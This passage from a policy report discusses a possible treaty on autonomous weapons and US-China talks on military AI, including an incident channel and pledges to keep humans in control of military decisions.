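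More than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty on autonomous weapons at the November 2026 conference, so many states would be willing to take part. They could refuse to buy, finance or host forbidden swarms, and could stop their companies from supplying parts. Belgium, where SWIFT is based, supports a treaty, but the European Union as a whole decides whether to disconnect a bank from SWIFT.

Most of the main drone and chip producers would be missing from such a treaty. If countries that normally buy four-fifths of Arvania's copper stayed out, the result would be close to the bottom row of the copper table. Members could therefore set a rule and condemn states that broke it long before they could coerce anyone. They would also have inspectors and procedures in place, and a reluctant supplier could join later, as France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

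### American and Chinese talks on AI

The United States and China could do more than any other two governments to close the gaps in supply. Their officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently.

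US-China contacts became more frequent in 2026. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in September to discuss trade and AI (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). At a summit in Washington a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The next exchange was due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

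Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society, an American policy organisation, told CCTV News that, as far as he knew, the incident channel was already operating. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that in mid-November public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

It is also unclear whether the promised exchange took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. But the American and Chinese accounts of their meeting do not mention a separate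 session of officials, so the dialogue may have consisted only of the leaders' conversation.

That agenda of testing and incident alerts concerns civilian models more than weapons. The Shenzhen meeting went further, if Bessent's account is right. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. VOA notes that this understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention the armed forces.

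Even if both leaders accept Bessent's wording, it would restrict very little. A commander who orders 10,000 autonomous drones into a city has launched the operation himself, even if the drones then choose their own targets. Nobody has defined "major" or "involved", and neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

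A rule requiring human review of AI findings would still make a false accusation over weapons of mass destruction less likely to end in violence. According to CCTV News, CNN reported in September that a US military analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the report and found the mistake.

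At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but on his return to Washington he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", without giving details. He may prefer a deal between the United States and China to one that gives other states a vote, which would be consistent with the American boycott of the UN exchange in June. A body with broad membership could still use such a deal if the two governments later wrote it into a treaty.

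The United States and China continued to compete over chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on processor exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips abroad, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met that week and agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put their understanding on military AI in writing.
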